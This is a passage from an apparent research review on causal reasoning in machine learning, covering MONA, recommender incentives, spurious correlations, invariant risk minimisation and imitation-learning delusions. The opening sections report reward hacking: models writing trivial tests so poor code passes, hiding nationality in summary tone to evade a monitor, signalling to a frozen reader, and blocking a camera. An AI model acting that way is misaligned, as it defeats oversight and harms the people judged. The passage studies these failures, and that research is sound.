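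The researchers tested MONA on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 language model, in two tasks with two steps each. In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. They rewarded it for writing correct tests, even if the tests covered the problem poorly, and then for writing code that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that poor code could pass. It got more reward than the model trained with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests. They ran each training method ten times. To give the model something to learn, they had first prompted it to act as a bad programmer, which they think may have affected its learning in subtle ways.

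In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. By design, the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision 70 per cent of the time and nationality matched it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than was possible without using nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities than for others. In one example, an English applicant's narrow margin between income and expenses was described as a concern, while an otherwise identical Welsh applicant got a favourable summary. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, this model's score fell sharply. The MONA model's score barely changed, and it was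 about as high as possible without using nationality.

The loan result does not show that the monitor taught the model to hide nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, but the model with ordinary training still hid it in the tone of the summary. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

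MONA works only if the approval does not depend on what actually happens. In a variant of the loan task, a frozen copy of a model made the decision from each summary, and that decision served as the approval. The trained model quickly learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, because the whole route from the hidden signal to the reward now fell within the single step between writing and approval. MONA also can't prevent a trick that needs only one step, such as code that recognises the expected test cases and prints the right answers.

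The main objection is that an agent trained this way loses useful plans along with harmful ones. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A MONA agent would have had difficulty learning that move, because no overseer would have approved of it. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback. They reply that an overseer can judge a plan without being able to invent it, and that imperfect approval may be good enough. They added random errors to the approval in a gridworld where an agent could block a camera to be rewarded for two boxes instead of one. Even with large errors, the agent did the task well without blocking the camera at some planning horizon, though that horizon sometimes had to be longer than one step. Longer horizons also made blocking the camera more likely. In 2025 they did not recommend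 MONA for existing systems, because they thought developers could still detect and correct reward hacking in them.

### Ignorance and indifference

An agent that disregards an effect may be ignorant of it, because the model it plans with leaves the effect out. It may instead be able to predict the effect but be indifferent to it, because it gets no reward through that effect. Farquhar and colleagues describe this indifference when they write that a MONA agent may "know" how to cheat at a later step but does not "care" about the reward it would get there.

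An agent's implicit causal model is defined by its behaviour, so the two agents have the same implicit model as long as they choose the same actions. Farquhar and colleagues make a closely related point in their work on path-specific objectives. An agent trained on such an objective acts optimally for a diagram without the arrows into the delicate part, and they argue that its incentives should be read from that diagram. A recommender can therefore accurately predict how its posts will change a user's opinions and still have an implicit model in which the posts don't affect those opinions.

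The ignorant and indifferent agents behave differently when the objective changes. A penalty for shifting users' opinions does nothing to stop an ignorant recommender, whose model omits that effect, but an indifferent one can respond at once because its model includes it. Including the effect is dangerous if a mistake in the objective rewards it. When approval in the loan task began to depend on a reader's decision, the trained model already had a link between tone and readers, so it only had to learn that tone could earn reward. An agent without that link in its model would have had to discover it first.

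Indifference also seems more durable than ignorance in a system that keeps learning. An ignorant recommender may get more clicks than it predicted and correct its model, whereas an indifferent one predicts its clicks correctly and gets no reward for the extra ones, so more data gives it no error to correct.

A weakness of indifference is that it determines only which actions the reward favours. If two actions score equally, something else decides between them, such as a disposition from an earlier stage of training. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with an instilled character might pursue strategies that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. An ignorant agent with the same disposition would not know how to carry out such strategies.

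An agent that ignores changes to its goals can also waste effort. In the gridworld, such an agent may spend hours moving rocks into the goal area, then hours taking them out after it meets the user. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that anticipates these changes, but cannot gain from influencing them, can prepare for several possible goals and may be more careful to avoid actions it would later regret.

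### Incentives that return through an outer loop

Even if a learning rule gives an agent no reason to exploit an effect, another part of the training process may give it one. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change the data they later receive. A recommender, for example, can become more accurate by learning what its users like, as intended, or by making them easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to use the second method hidden as long as the system does not pursue it, and warn that changing the learning algorithm or the training set-up can reveal it.

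Their test simulates a population of recommenders, each a small neural network that learns to predict which topics its current users will click on. Users visit more often when they get good recommendations, and they become more interested in whatever they see. A network's own learning rule does not reward it for changing its users. But an outer loop periodically replaces the worst-performing networks with copies of the best, a method called population-based training. Networks perform better when their users have become more predictable, so the outer loop selects for networks that make their users predictable.

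Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves each network to a different group of users at every step, so that the network does not immediately benefit from the changes it has caused. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this weakens the incentive without removing it, because the number of groups is limited and each network eventually returns to the same users. In their version of the simulation, with ten types of user and ten types of article, context swapping at first slowed the networks' learning, and users' preferences changed less. Later it made the networks more accurate, and preferences ended up changing more than without it.

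Farquhar and colleagues instead applied a path-specific objective to the outer loop. To compare networks, the loop scored each one as if its users' preferences had developed without its influence, for example by holding preferences at their initial values. Over 100 runs, preferences changed less than with no intervention, and the recommendations remained about as accurate. Preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommender chose articles at random, because simulated users come to like what they see.

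Developers can create an outer loop without writing one into the training program. If a company trains several recommenders that learn only from immediate clicks, then keeps whichever has the highest engagement after six months, it favours those that changed their users in ways that raised engagement. A company would create the same kind of loop if it trained several MONA agents and released the one with the best long-run results.

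## Spurious correlations learned from training data

Training can also leave a system with a wrong implicit causal model that nobody chose. Developers usually train a predictor by *empirical risk minimisation*, which means adjusting it to minimise its average error on a set of examples. The ideal result gives P(Y | X = x), where X is the input features and Y is the target. The method does not estimate P(Y | do(X = x)), so any feature that carries information about the target will lower the error, whether or not it causes the target.

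The dieter with the reversed arrow went wrong because she used only the correlations specified in her causal graph. A large neural network can use every correlation in its data, including those that will disappear when conditions change.

### Confounding, selection and effects of the target

A feature may predict the target because the two have a common cause. If the hospital that takes the sickest patients also owns an unusual scanner, a model trained on images from several hospitals can partly diagnose disease by recognising the scanner. The hospital is a confounder, and the model's diagnoses will get worse if the hospital stops using the scanner.

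The way people collect examples can also create a spurious correlation. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of a network trained to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts, so the network learns to label green landscapes as cows. It then misclassifies a cow on a beach.

Selection can even create correlations between unrelated features. Suppose half of all wildlife photographs are sharp and half show a rare species, independently of each other, and an archive accepts any photograph that meets at least one of these conditions. Half of the archive's sharp photographs show a rare species, but all of its blurred ones do. A classifier trained on the archive will learn to predict a rare species whenever a photograph is blurred.

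A third kind of feature is an effect of the target. Arjovsky and colleagues give this example:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ is a cause of the target Y, and X₂ is an effect of it. The most accurate linear prediction of Y from both is

X₁ / (σ² + 1) + X₂ · σ² / (σ² + 1)

When σ² is 10, the cause, X₁, gets a weight of 0.09 and the effect, X₂, gets 0.91. Predicting from both gives an average squared error of about 0.9, compared with 10 for the cause alone, so using the effect is right for this data. But if someone sets X₂ to 1,000, the prediction jumps to around 909 while Y stays where it was. When X₁ is the only input, its weight is 1 whatever σ² is, and changing X₂ does not affect the prediction.

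In the terms of the first section, X₂ has value of information in the training environment, and there is a response incentive on it. The predictor goes wrong only because, in its implicit causal model, the link between X₂ and Y persists under intervention.

Misleading features are also often simpler to detect than the real ones, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out. A large patch of green, for example, is simpler to detect than the shape of a cow. Neural networks usually have enough parameters to fit their training examples in many ways, and the usual training methods tend to find the simpler ones.

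Arjovsky and colleagues also suggest why ordinary training often works. When people label images by looking at them, the image causes the label, and people label in much the same way everywhere. But a network that predicts biopsy results from X-rays may be predicting a cause from its effects, and that relation is more likely to vary between places.

### The coloured digits

To test these ideas, Arjovsky and colleagues altered a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then switched a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured each image red or green to match the label at a rate that depended on the environment:

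| Environment | Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 75% | 80% |
| Second training environment | 75% | 90% |
| Test | 75% | 10% |

In the combined training data, colour agrees with the label 85 per cent of the time. When shape and colour point to different labels, colour is right with probability

0.85 × 0.25 / (0.85 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 0.75) ≈ 0.65

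The most accurate predictor therefore follows the colour every time. Shape affects only how confident it should be, which is 94 per cent when the two agree and 65 per cent when they don't. Such a predictor would be right 85 per cent of the time in training and 10 per cent in the test. The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4 and 17.1 per cent. (It presumably beat 85 per cent by memorising some of the training images.)

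The stronger the spurious correlation in training, the less accurate the model is when that correlation is reversed. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the experiment with a simpler task in which shape alone gives about 85 per cent accuracy. As the agreement between colour and label in training rises from 50 to 98 per cent, training accuracy approaches 99 per cent, while accuracy on a test with the colours reversed falls to 14 per cent. A predictor that uses only shape stays near 85 per cent throughout.

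Photographs of traffic show a milder version of the same effect. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) studied the detection of buses and trucks, which are mostly white in the data. Raising the colour bias in training from 0.75 to 0.9 improved truck detection by 4.2 per cent on data with the same bias but reduced it by 21 per cent on an unbiased test.

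### Invariant risk minimisation

The two training environments contain a clue that colour is unreliable, since its agreement with the label differs between them. Developers normally destroy this clue by pooling and shuffling their data. Arjovsky and colleagues keep the environments separate and look for a representation Φ of the input for which one and the same classifier w is the best choice in every environment. This is *invariant risk minimisation*, or IRM:

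minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, where w must also minimise Rᵉ(· ∘ Φ) in each training environment e

Rᵉ is the average error in environment e, and w ∘ Φ means applying w to the output of Φ. A classifier that relies on colour should be 80 per cent confident in the first environment and 90 per cent confident in the second, so no single colour-based classifier is best in both. A classifier that relies on shape should be 75 per cent confident in both.

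This problem is too hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation called IRMv1. It lets Φ make the whole prediction and minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Here w is a number that multiplies the network's output. If the network follows colour with 85 per cent confidence, a slightly smaller w would reduce its error in the first environment and a slightly larger one would reduce it in the second. The gradient ∇_w measures how much such small changes would reduce the error, and λ sets how heavily training penalises that gradient.

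| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

The greyscale network did better than IRM because someone already knew that colour was the problem and had removed it from the images. IRM is meant for cases where nobody knows which feature is misleading. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM works for linear models with enough varied environments, but they couldn't extend the proof to networks like the one in this experiment.

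Two of the researchers behind IRM soon published less encouraging results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image datasets. Averaged over the datasets, ordinary training scored 67.0 per cent in unfamiliar conditions and IRM 66.0. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. On the coloured digits, the two scored 52.0 and 51.8 per cent. (These are averages over three tests, each of which held out a different environment, so they aren't comparable with the 17.1 per cent above.)

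The result for the coloured digits depends on how settings such as λ are chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz normally chose the settings that gave the best accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, where a network that relies on colour has the advantage. When they chose settings by accuracy in the test environment instead, IRM scored 70.2 per cent and ordinary training 58.5. They consider this comparison unfair, because a developer would not have data from the conditions in which the system will be used. The original experiment also needed careful tuning. According to *Fishr* (2021), its settings, including a λ of about 91,257, came from a random search over 50 trials.

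The seven-dataset average is weaker evidence about spurious correlations than it seems. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, apart from the coloured digits, the datasets change what the images look like but probably not how they relate to their labels. A tie on photographs and cartoons of the same objects therefore doesn't show that IRM fails to stop a model from relying on a spurious cue like colour.

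But IRM has also done badly in more direct tests. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original code to another version of the coloured digits, and IRM never did better than ordinary training, although converting the images to greyscale worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that IRMv1 failed most clearly when colour was the reliable feature and shape was misleading. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) concludes that IRMv1 does not reliably achieve the intended invariance and can overfit to spurious features. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a study by Dranker and colleagues, who found that IRM brought little gain over ordinary training when a model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

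*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) tested other remedies, which use a few unlabelled images from the new conditions, on pictures of birds, faces and coloured digits. Some scored below ordinary training. Several well-known methods train the network to represent the old and new images similarly, which can mean matching the backgrounds instead of the birds. The paper reports that its own method, which prepares for a range of plausible test conditions, improved on ordinary training by 38.9 per cent on the birds and 49.5 per cent on the faces, but only 6.6 per cent on the digits.

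### Causal confusion in imitation learning

A system that acts affects its own later inputs, unlike one that only labels images, and this can turn a small reliance on the wrong feature into complete failure. In *imitation learning*, a system learns a task from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, *behavioural cloning*, trains a network to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation and then has the network take the actions it predicts.

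de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a car whose camera shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these recordings can learn to brake because the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. If the dashboard is out of view, an identical network learns to brake for pedestrians and drives well.

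An invented example shows why a network might learn to copy the light. A hazard lasts 20 moments, the road is then clear for 180, and the cycle repeats. The expert brakes exactly while the hazard lasts, and the light shows whether the expert was braking a moment ago. A network that copies the light agrees with the expert in 198 of every 200 moments, or 99 per cent. But when the network itself drives, the light is off at the start, so the network never brakes.

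De Haan and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak car has to climb a hill; Hopper, in which a one-legged robot has to move forward; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. They trained one network on the ordinary input and another on the same input plus the expert's previous action, given as an extra number or as a digit in the corner of the screen. Both predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings held back from training. As the number of demonstrations grew, the first network's score approached the expert's. The second network needed many more demonstrations to reach a similar score, or never reached it. In Pong, the second network predicted the expert's actions better than the first but played worse.

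They found the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, set in the realistic streets of the game Grand Theft Auto V:

| | With the car's recent path | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-back recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted more accurately but drove worse, so a developer who compared the two networks on recordings alone would have picked the wrong one.

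As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues train a single network to predict an expert's actions from any subset of the input features, by blanking out a random subset each time. They then let the network act with different subsets and record the total reward of each run. A regression on these rewards estimates how much each feature helps or harms, so they don't have to try all 2ⁿ subsets of n features. Alternatively, they ask the expert what to do in the situations where the network's actions differ most from one subset to another.

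In MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the true causes of the expert's actions within tens of trial runs. It fully offset the harm from the extra digit in Pong and UpNDown, and helped considerably in Enduro. Asking the expert worked in MountainCar and Hopper, with far fewer questions than the standard method of expert correction, but did not work in the Atari games.

The recordings alone would not have been enough to identify what caused the expert's actions. In MountainCar, the previous action carried more information about the expert's next action than one of the two real causes did (0.654 bits against 0.377). A standard way to separate causes from mere correlates is to check which features still carry information after accounting for the previous state and action. None of the three features carried more than 0.027 bits on this test, because the past almost completely determines the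 present state, so the test would have missed both real causes.

The method also requires each feature to represent one thing. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled MountainCar's three inputs together, the score after trial runs fell from −137 to −145, and the score after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. They tested the method only in simple simulations and left realistic driving for later work.

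### Whether the fault is causal

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, accept that cloned policies latch on to their own past actions, but deny that this is a causal problem. They use the standard definition, by which a situation s and an action a are unconfounded if

P(a | do(s)) = P(a | s)

De Haan and colleagues called the previous state and action a confounder. Spencer and colleagues reply that the network receives all the relevant information in these experiments, so the equation holds. Cloning would recover the expert's policy if the network could represent it and had unlimited data covering every situation. They attribute cloning's failures to too little data or too limited a network, with feedback making the problem worse.

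When a policy makes a mistake, it ends up in a situation the expert rarely visited, where it is more likely to make another. If it errs with probability ε at each of T steps, the total error can grow as T²ε instead of Tε. For a policy that errs once in a thousand steps, that means up to 10 errors in a run of 100 steps instead of an average of 0.1.

Spencer and colleagues support their view with experiments where plain cloning from 25 demonstrations came close to the expert on most standard tasks. In MountainCar it scored −107.8 against the expert's −99.6, and in Hopper 3,258 against 3,554. They also say they got reasonable results when they repeated earlier experiments, including some by de Haan and colleagues, with better optimisation and different networks, though their main table covers only the common benchmarks. Their remedy uses a simulator to find which situations the trained policy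 reaches, then gives more weight to demonstrations of those situations. They proved that this can prevent errors from compounding if the expert also sometimes visits each situation the policy reaches, but cloning did so well on the benchmarks that there was almost nothing left to improve.

Which side is right depends on whether the network has all the information the expert had. In the brake light example, if the camera always detects the hazard, its images predict the expert's actions perfectly, while the brake light predicts them only 99 per cent of the time. With enough data, a good network will rely on the camera, as Spencer and colleagues expect.

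Now let the camera misjudge the road in 3 per cent of moments, at random. When the light is off and the camera shows a hazard, it is usually a false alarm, because the first moment of a real hazard comes only once in every 180 moments with the light off:

P(brake | light off, camera shows hazard) = 0.97 / (0.97 + 179 × 0.03) ≈ 0.15

A network that judges each moment separately will predict that the expert drives on, so it never starts to brake, however many demonstrations it gets. If someone set the light to off regardless of what the car had been doing, its state would say nothing about the hazard, and the answer would be different:

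P(brake | do(light off), camera shows hazard) = (0.1 × 0.97) / (0.1 × 0.97 + 0.9 × 0.03) ≈ 0.78

The real hazard, which the camera sometimes misses, causes both the brake light and the braking, so it is a confounder by Spencer and colleagues' definition. They concede that an unobserved confounder would make cloning fail even with unlimited data. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) both treat the road hazard as the hidden common cause in the brake light example. Human drivers notice things that a camera misses, so the case with a hidden hazard seems closer to real driving than the benchmarks are.

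The dispute affects which remedy to choose, because collecting more of the same recordings helps only in the first case. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, propose a remedy that needs neither rewards nor further questions to the expert. They start the system in states they choose and use the results to work out which features to hide from the network. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides a feature that influences the expert. They tested it on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole and moving a two-jointed arm.

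### Shortcuts in large models

*Shortcut learning* is reliance on a feature that works in training but not in general. There is a good argument that scale should reduce it. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that if some predictor makes no errors in any environment, ordinary training can find it, given data from a great many environments. Spencer and colleagues recommend plenty of data and a flexible network wherever the network can fully imitate the expert. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz provide some evidence for this approach. Their ordinary training outperformed every earlier published result they compared it with, partly because they used a larger network and more varied versions of each training image.

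Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that scale has not solved the problem, though much of it comes from models that have since been replaced. Tests of how well models handle unfamiliar conditions may also overstate progress, because a model trained on much of the internet may already have seen images like those in the test. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that this contamination often explains large models' success on such tests.

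*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images. It collected 124 spurious patterns from real questions, in which a feature that usually accompanies the right answer points to the wrong one. The best model answered fewer than 40 per cent of these questions correctly. Because the benchmark consists of misleading cases, this figure does not estimate how often the models go wrong in ordinary use. An attempt to correct the problem improved scores on the benchmark but reduced the models' overall performance, which suggests that some of their ordinary accuracy came from the same correlations.

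In text, grammar can act as a shortcut. If most of a model's training questions with a certain sentence pattern are about geography, the model can learn to use the pattern to decide what kind of answer to give. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models rely on such links between syntax and subject area, and do worse when a familiar pattern appears with an unfamiliar subject. Its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are less certain, because nobody outside the companies can confirm that these models were trained on the dataset containing the correlation. It did not test models that reason at length before answering, which might rely less on these patterns.

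Shortcuts can also affect tests of causal reasoning. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that further training on artificial causal problems greatly improved a language model's accuracy, and that Chen and colleagues found similar gains. Neither result shows whether the model learned to reason about causes or to recognise how the problems were built. The paper also cites Chang, who uses the term *rung collapse* for answering a question about an intervention as if it were about a correlation.

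Varied data can even create a shortcut, depending on how the variety is distributed. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) found shortcut learning in robots trained on large collections of demonstrations. It linked the problem to a lack of diversity within the parts of a collection and to *fragmentation*, meaning sharp differences between the parts. It did not identify which shortcuts robots learn from the biggest collections, but a simple example shows how fragmentation can produce one. Suppose one laboratory films a robot picking up cups, always with the camera on the left, and another films a robot opening drawers, always with the camera on the right. Each laboratory's recordings show only one task and one camera angle, so neither set alone links the two. In the combined data, however, the camera angle perfectly predicts the task. A robot trained on it may reach for a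 drawer whenever the camera is on the right, even if someone has asked for a cup. More laboratories with the same habits could add variety without weakening this link, but recordings of both tasks from both sides would weaken it.

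## Agents that treat their own actions as evidence

An agent can go wrong by treating its own past actions as if the expert had chosen them. The cloned driver in the brake light example makes the same mistake when it relies on a light that no longer reveals what an expert has seen. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of human drivers who know the weather forecast and slow down when the road may be icy. A car trained on recordings of their driving does not get the forecast. In the recordings, fast driving is good evidence that there is no ice, so the car may treat its own high speed as evidence that the road is safe.

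*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this error and calls it *self-delusion*. It affects sequence models, such as language models, which learn to predict each item in a sequence from the items before it. A model that has learned to predict an expert's next action can stand in for the expert by taking the action it predicts.

### Two boxes

In the paper's simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The prize is in box θ, which is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The expert knows θ and always opens that box. The model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but nothing recorded before the choice reveals θ.

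The model predicts the expert perfectly well. It gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert has opened box 1, it is certain of the prize:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) × P(θ = 1) / P(a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1

Now let the model choose. It knows only that the expert opens each box half the time, so it picks one at random. If it picks box 1, the same formula makes it certain that the prize is there, and half the time it finds a frog. Its choice had nothing to do with θ, so the right belief is

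P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 1/2

The agent's implicit causal model wrongly includes an arrow from the location of the prize to the agent's own choice. The location influences only the expert's choice. More records would not correct the mistake, because the person who opens a box finds a prize in every record.

The right belief depends on the causal graph, not just on who acted. If a host waited for the agent to choose a box and then put the prize in it, the agent would be right to feel certain that the prize was there.

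### When failure makes the agent more confident

An agent that acts repeatedly can learn from the results, but its mistaken inferences from its own actions may outweigh them. In another of Ortega and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which machine is best, and picks it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent.

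Suppose the agent tries machine 3 first and gets nothing. If it treats the choice as the expert's, its belief that machine 3 is the best becomes

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.15 / 0.45 ≈ 0.33

If it treats the choice as an intervention, the 0.6 and the 0.1 drop out:

0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) ≈ 0.08

It started at 0.2, so the deluded agent has become more confident in a machine because it tried it and lost. In one of the paper's three sample runs, such an agent chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although machine 1 was the best. Another run settled on machine 1, and the last mostly chose machine 2. All three agents that treated their actions as interventions tried several machines and came to favour machine 1. (The printed runs are more repetitive than the stated probabilities would normally produce, since an agent copying this expert should choose even a machine it is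 sure of only 60 per cent of the time.)

In this example, the agent treats its choice of a machine as 6 to 1 evidence in that machine's favour, and a loss as only 3 to 1 evidence against it. If the best machine paid out 95 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent, a loss would count 19 to 1 against, and the agent would soon switch machines. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) varied the expert's reliability and the quality of the feedback in a similar task. They found that a small change in either could turn an agent that eventually matched the expert into one that repeated its first choice for 2,000 rounds and was right only one time in five.

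An imitator can therefore do worse when it learns from a better expert. If the expert picked the best machine 96 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent, the imitator would treat a single choice of its own as 96-to-1 evidence that the chosen machine, rather than any given alternative, was the best. Vuorio and colleagues likewise expect large delusions when the expert's choices are consistent and the environment's responses are noisy. Ortega and colleagues expect delusions to be negligible when observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

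Swamy and colleagues also tested simulated robots that had to run at a target speed. The expert knew the target, but on one of the two tasks the learner saw only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Adding a record of the last five steps made behavioural cloning perform worse on average, even though the record should have helped the learner work out the target.

### Learning from corrections and from recordings

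As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching*, which trains the agent on sequences that contain its own actions. The agent predicts what the expert would do and then acts on its prediction. The expert, who knows θ, says what he would have done at that point, and training makes the agent more likely to predict that answer. The history keeps the agent's action but not the expert's answer.

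Suppose the agent in the two-box example gets a second try. It opens box 1 at random and finds a frog in half the training runs, so it learns to expect a prize only half the time. Whenever it finds a frog, the expert tells it to open the other box, so it also learns to switch. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained to convergence in this way will treat its past actions as interventions.

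An older method called DAgger also has an expert correct the learner's own actions. It was designed to prepare the learner for situations that the expert never gets into, so a perfect imitator would have little need for it. But Ortega and colleagues argue that when the expert knows something the learner can't see, the corrections are necessary no matter how large the model and dataset are.

Swamy and colleagues prove that the average performance of a learner trained on its own actions will approach the expert's if the learner can eventually work out the hidden variable from its history and can recover from early mistakes. Behavioural cloning has no such guarantee, because its early mistakes can mislead it for the rest of the task. An expert can provide the corrections, or the learner can act in the environment or a simulator and try to match the expert's overall results.

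An agent that learns only from recordings can't find out what the expert would do after the agent's own actions. If the expert opened box 2 in a recording and the agent opens box 1, the recording doesn't show what the expert would have done after box 1 was opened. Switching to a recording that starts with box 1 doesn't help, because the prize is in box 1 in all of those recordings. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem and thought any solution would need assumptions about the hidden variable.

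Vuorio and colleagues identified assumptions under which an agent can learn to imitate an expert from recordings alone. The hidden variable must stay fixed within each recording, and there must be infinitely many recordings, each infinitely long, in which every action occurs infinitely often in every situation. The agent can then learn from each recording how that environment responds to every action. It can find the recordings whose environments responded as its own has, and copy the expert in those, without treating its own choice of actions as evidence. No real dataset meets these assumptions, so their practical method also lets the agent explore the environment.

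### An expert who has to find out

These problems arise because the expert knows something that the records leave out. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, studied demonstrations by an expert that has to experiment to learn what it needs to know. In their first experiment, a random causal graph connects five variables, A to E. The expert sets each variable in turn and watches what happens. It is then told to make one variable as large as possible, and uses what it has learned to do so.

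A network trained only to imitate these recordings learned to experiment and use the results. It was tested on graphs where the strongest influence on E ran through D, although D never affected E, even indirectly, in the training graphs. The network still earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the best ones more often than those of simpler rules, including rules based on correlations. When a cue marked five of ten variables as relevant, the network learned to test only those five, even in combinations absent from training.

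This result is consistent with the two-box argument. The expert's experiments follow a routine that doesn't depend on the hidden graph, so P(θ | a) and P(θ | do(a)) are equal for these actions. The expert's later choices do depend on the graph, but by then the recording contains the evidence for them. Similarly, a learner trained on records of an expert who had to look for the prize by trial and error would not acquire the delusion. Lampinen and colleagues describe their work as complementing Ortega and colleagues' and say that confounding remains a problem for passive learners.

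Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. Its task was to discover whether colour, shape or texture determined which object was correct. After four worked examples in which only two of these features mattered, it could identify the third as the one that mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. They point out that a language model's training text contains many descriptions of experiments and their results, from scientific papers to accounts of debugging. However, much of that text comes from people who already knew the answer and did not explain how they had found it.

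### Actions as evidence about the agent

A model can also wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about who is acting. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) calls this *predictor-policy incoherence* and illustrates it with a card game. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time regardless of later choices, and any other sequence loses.

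Suppose the model learns from players who choose at random. A quarter of those who start with a diamond win, as do half of those who start with a heart, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model instructed to play like a winner will therefore start with a heart two thirds of the time, as if a random player would choose its other two cards. But the model will choose those cards itself. If it started with a diamond, it would play two more, as every winner who started with a diamond did, and it would be certain to win.

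Retraining the model on its own winning games corrects this. The share of games that start with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that the process converges on optimal play if the original players sometimes try every move. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised a small model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first. Their measure of incoherence didn't fall steadily, but the theory guarantees a decrease only in the limit.

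Douglas and colleagues also tested retraining as a remedy for self-delusion, using a padlock with 15 switches. The last five settings changed from game to game, and only the experts in the training games knew them. A small model trained on those games learned that the lock opens once someone has flipped the last switches. It was then retrained on its own games, which were marked as failures if the lock stayed shut. This reduced its false confidence, and a measure of the gap between its predictions and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18, where zero would be perfect. But it opened the lock about as often as before, 17 per cent of the time compared with 16, because retraining did not give it the missing settings.

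Retraining a model on its own output does not always help. Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model retrained on web text that includes its own writing would only confirm its delusions. The padlock games recorded whether the lock opened, but text that a model has put on the web often comes with no similar record of whether it is correct.

Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes want to keep these errors. They could misspecify a model by design, choosing training data that leads it to simulate capable agents with mistaken beliefs about what they can influence. Further training on the model's own actions would tend to undo this misspecification.

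### Language models after pretraining

Self-delusion may help explain why language models stick to answers they have made up. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model can't identify the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing usually know who it is, so the model may treat its own sentence as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and continue on that basis. This is still a hypothesis, and it wouldn't explain why the model guessed instead of answering "I don't know".

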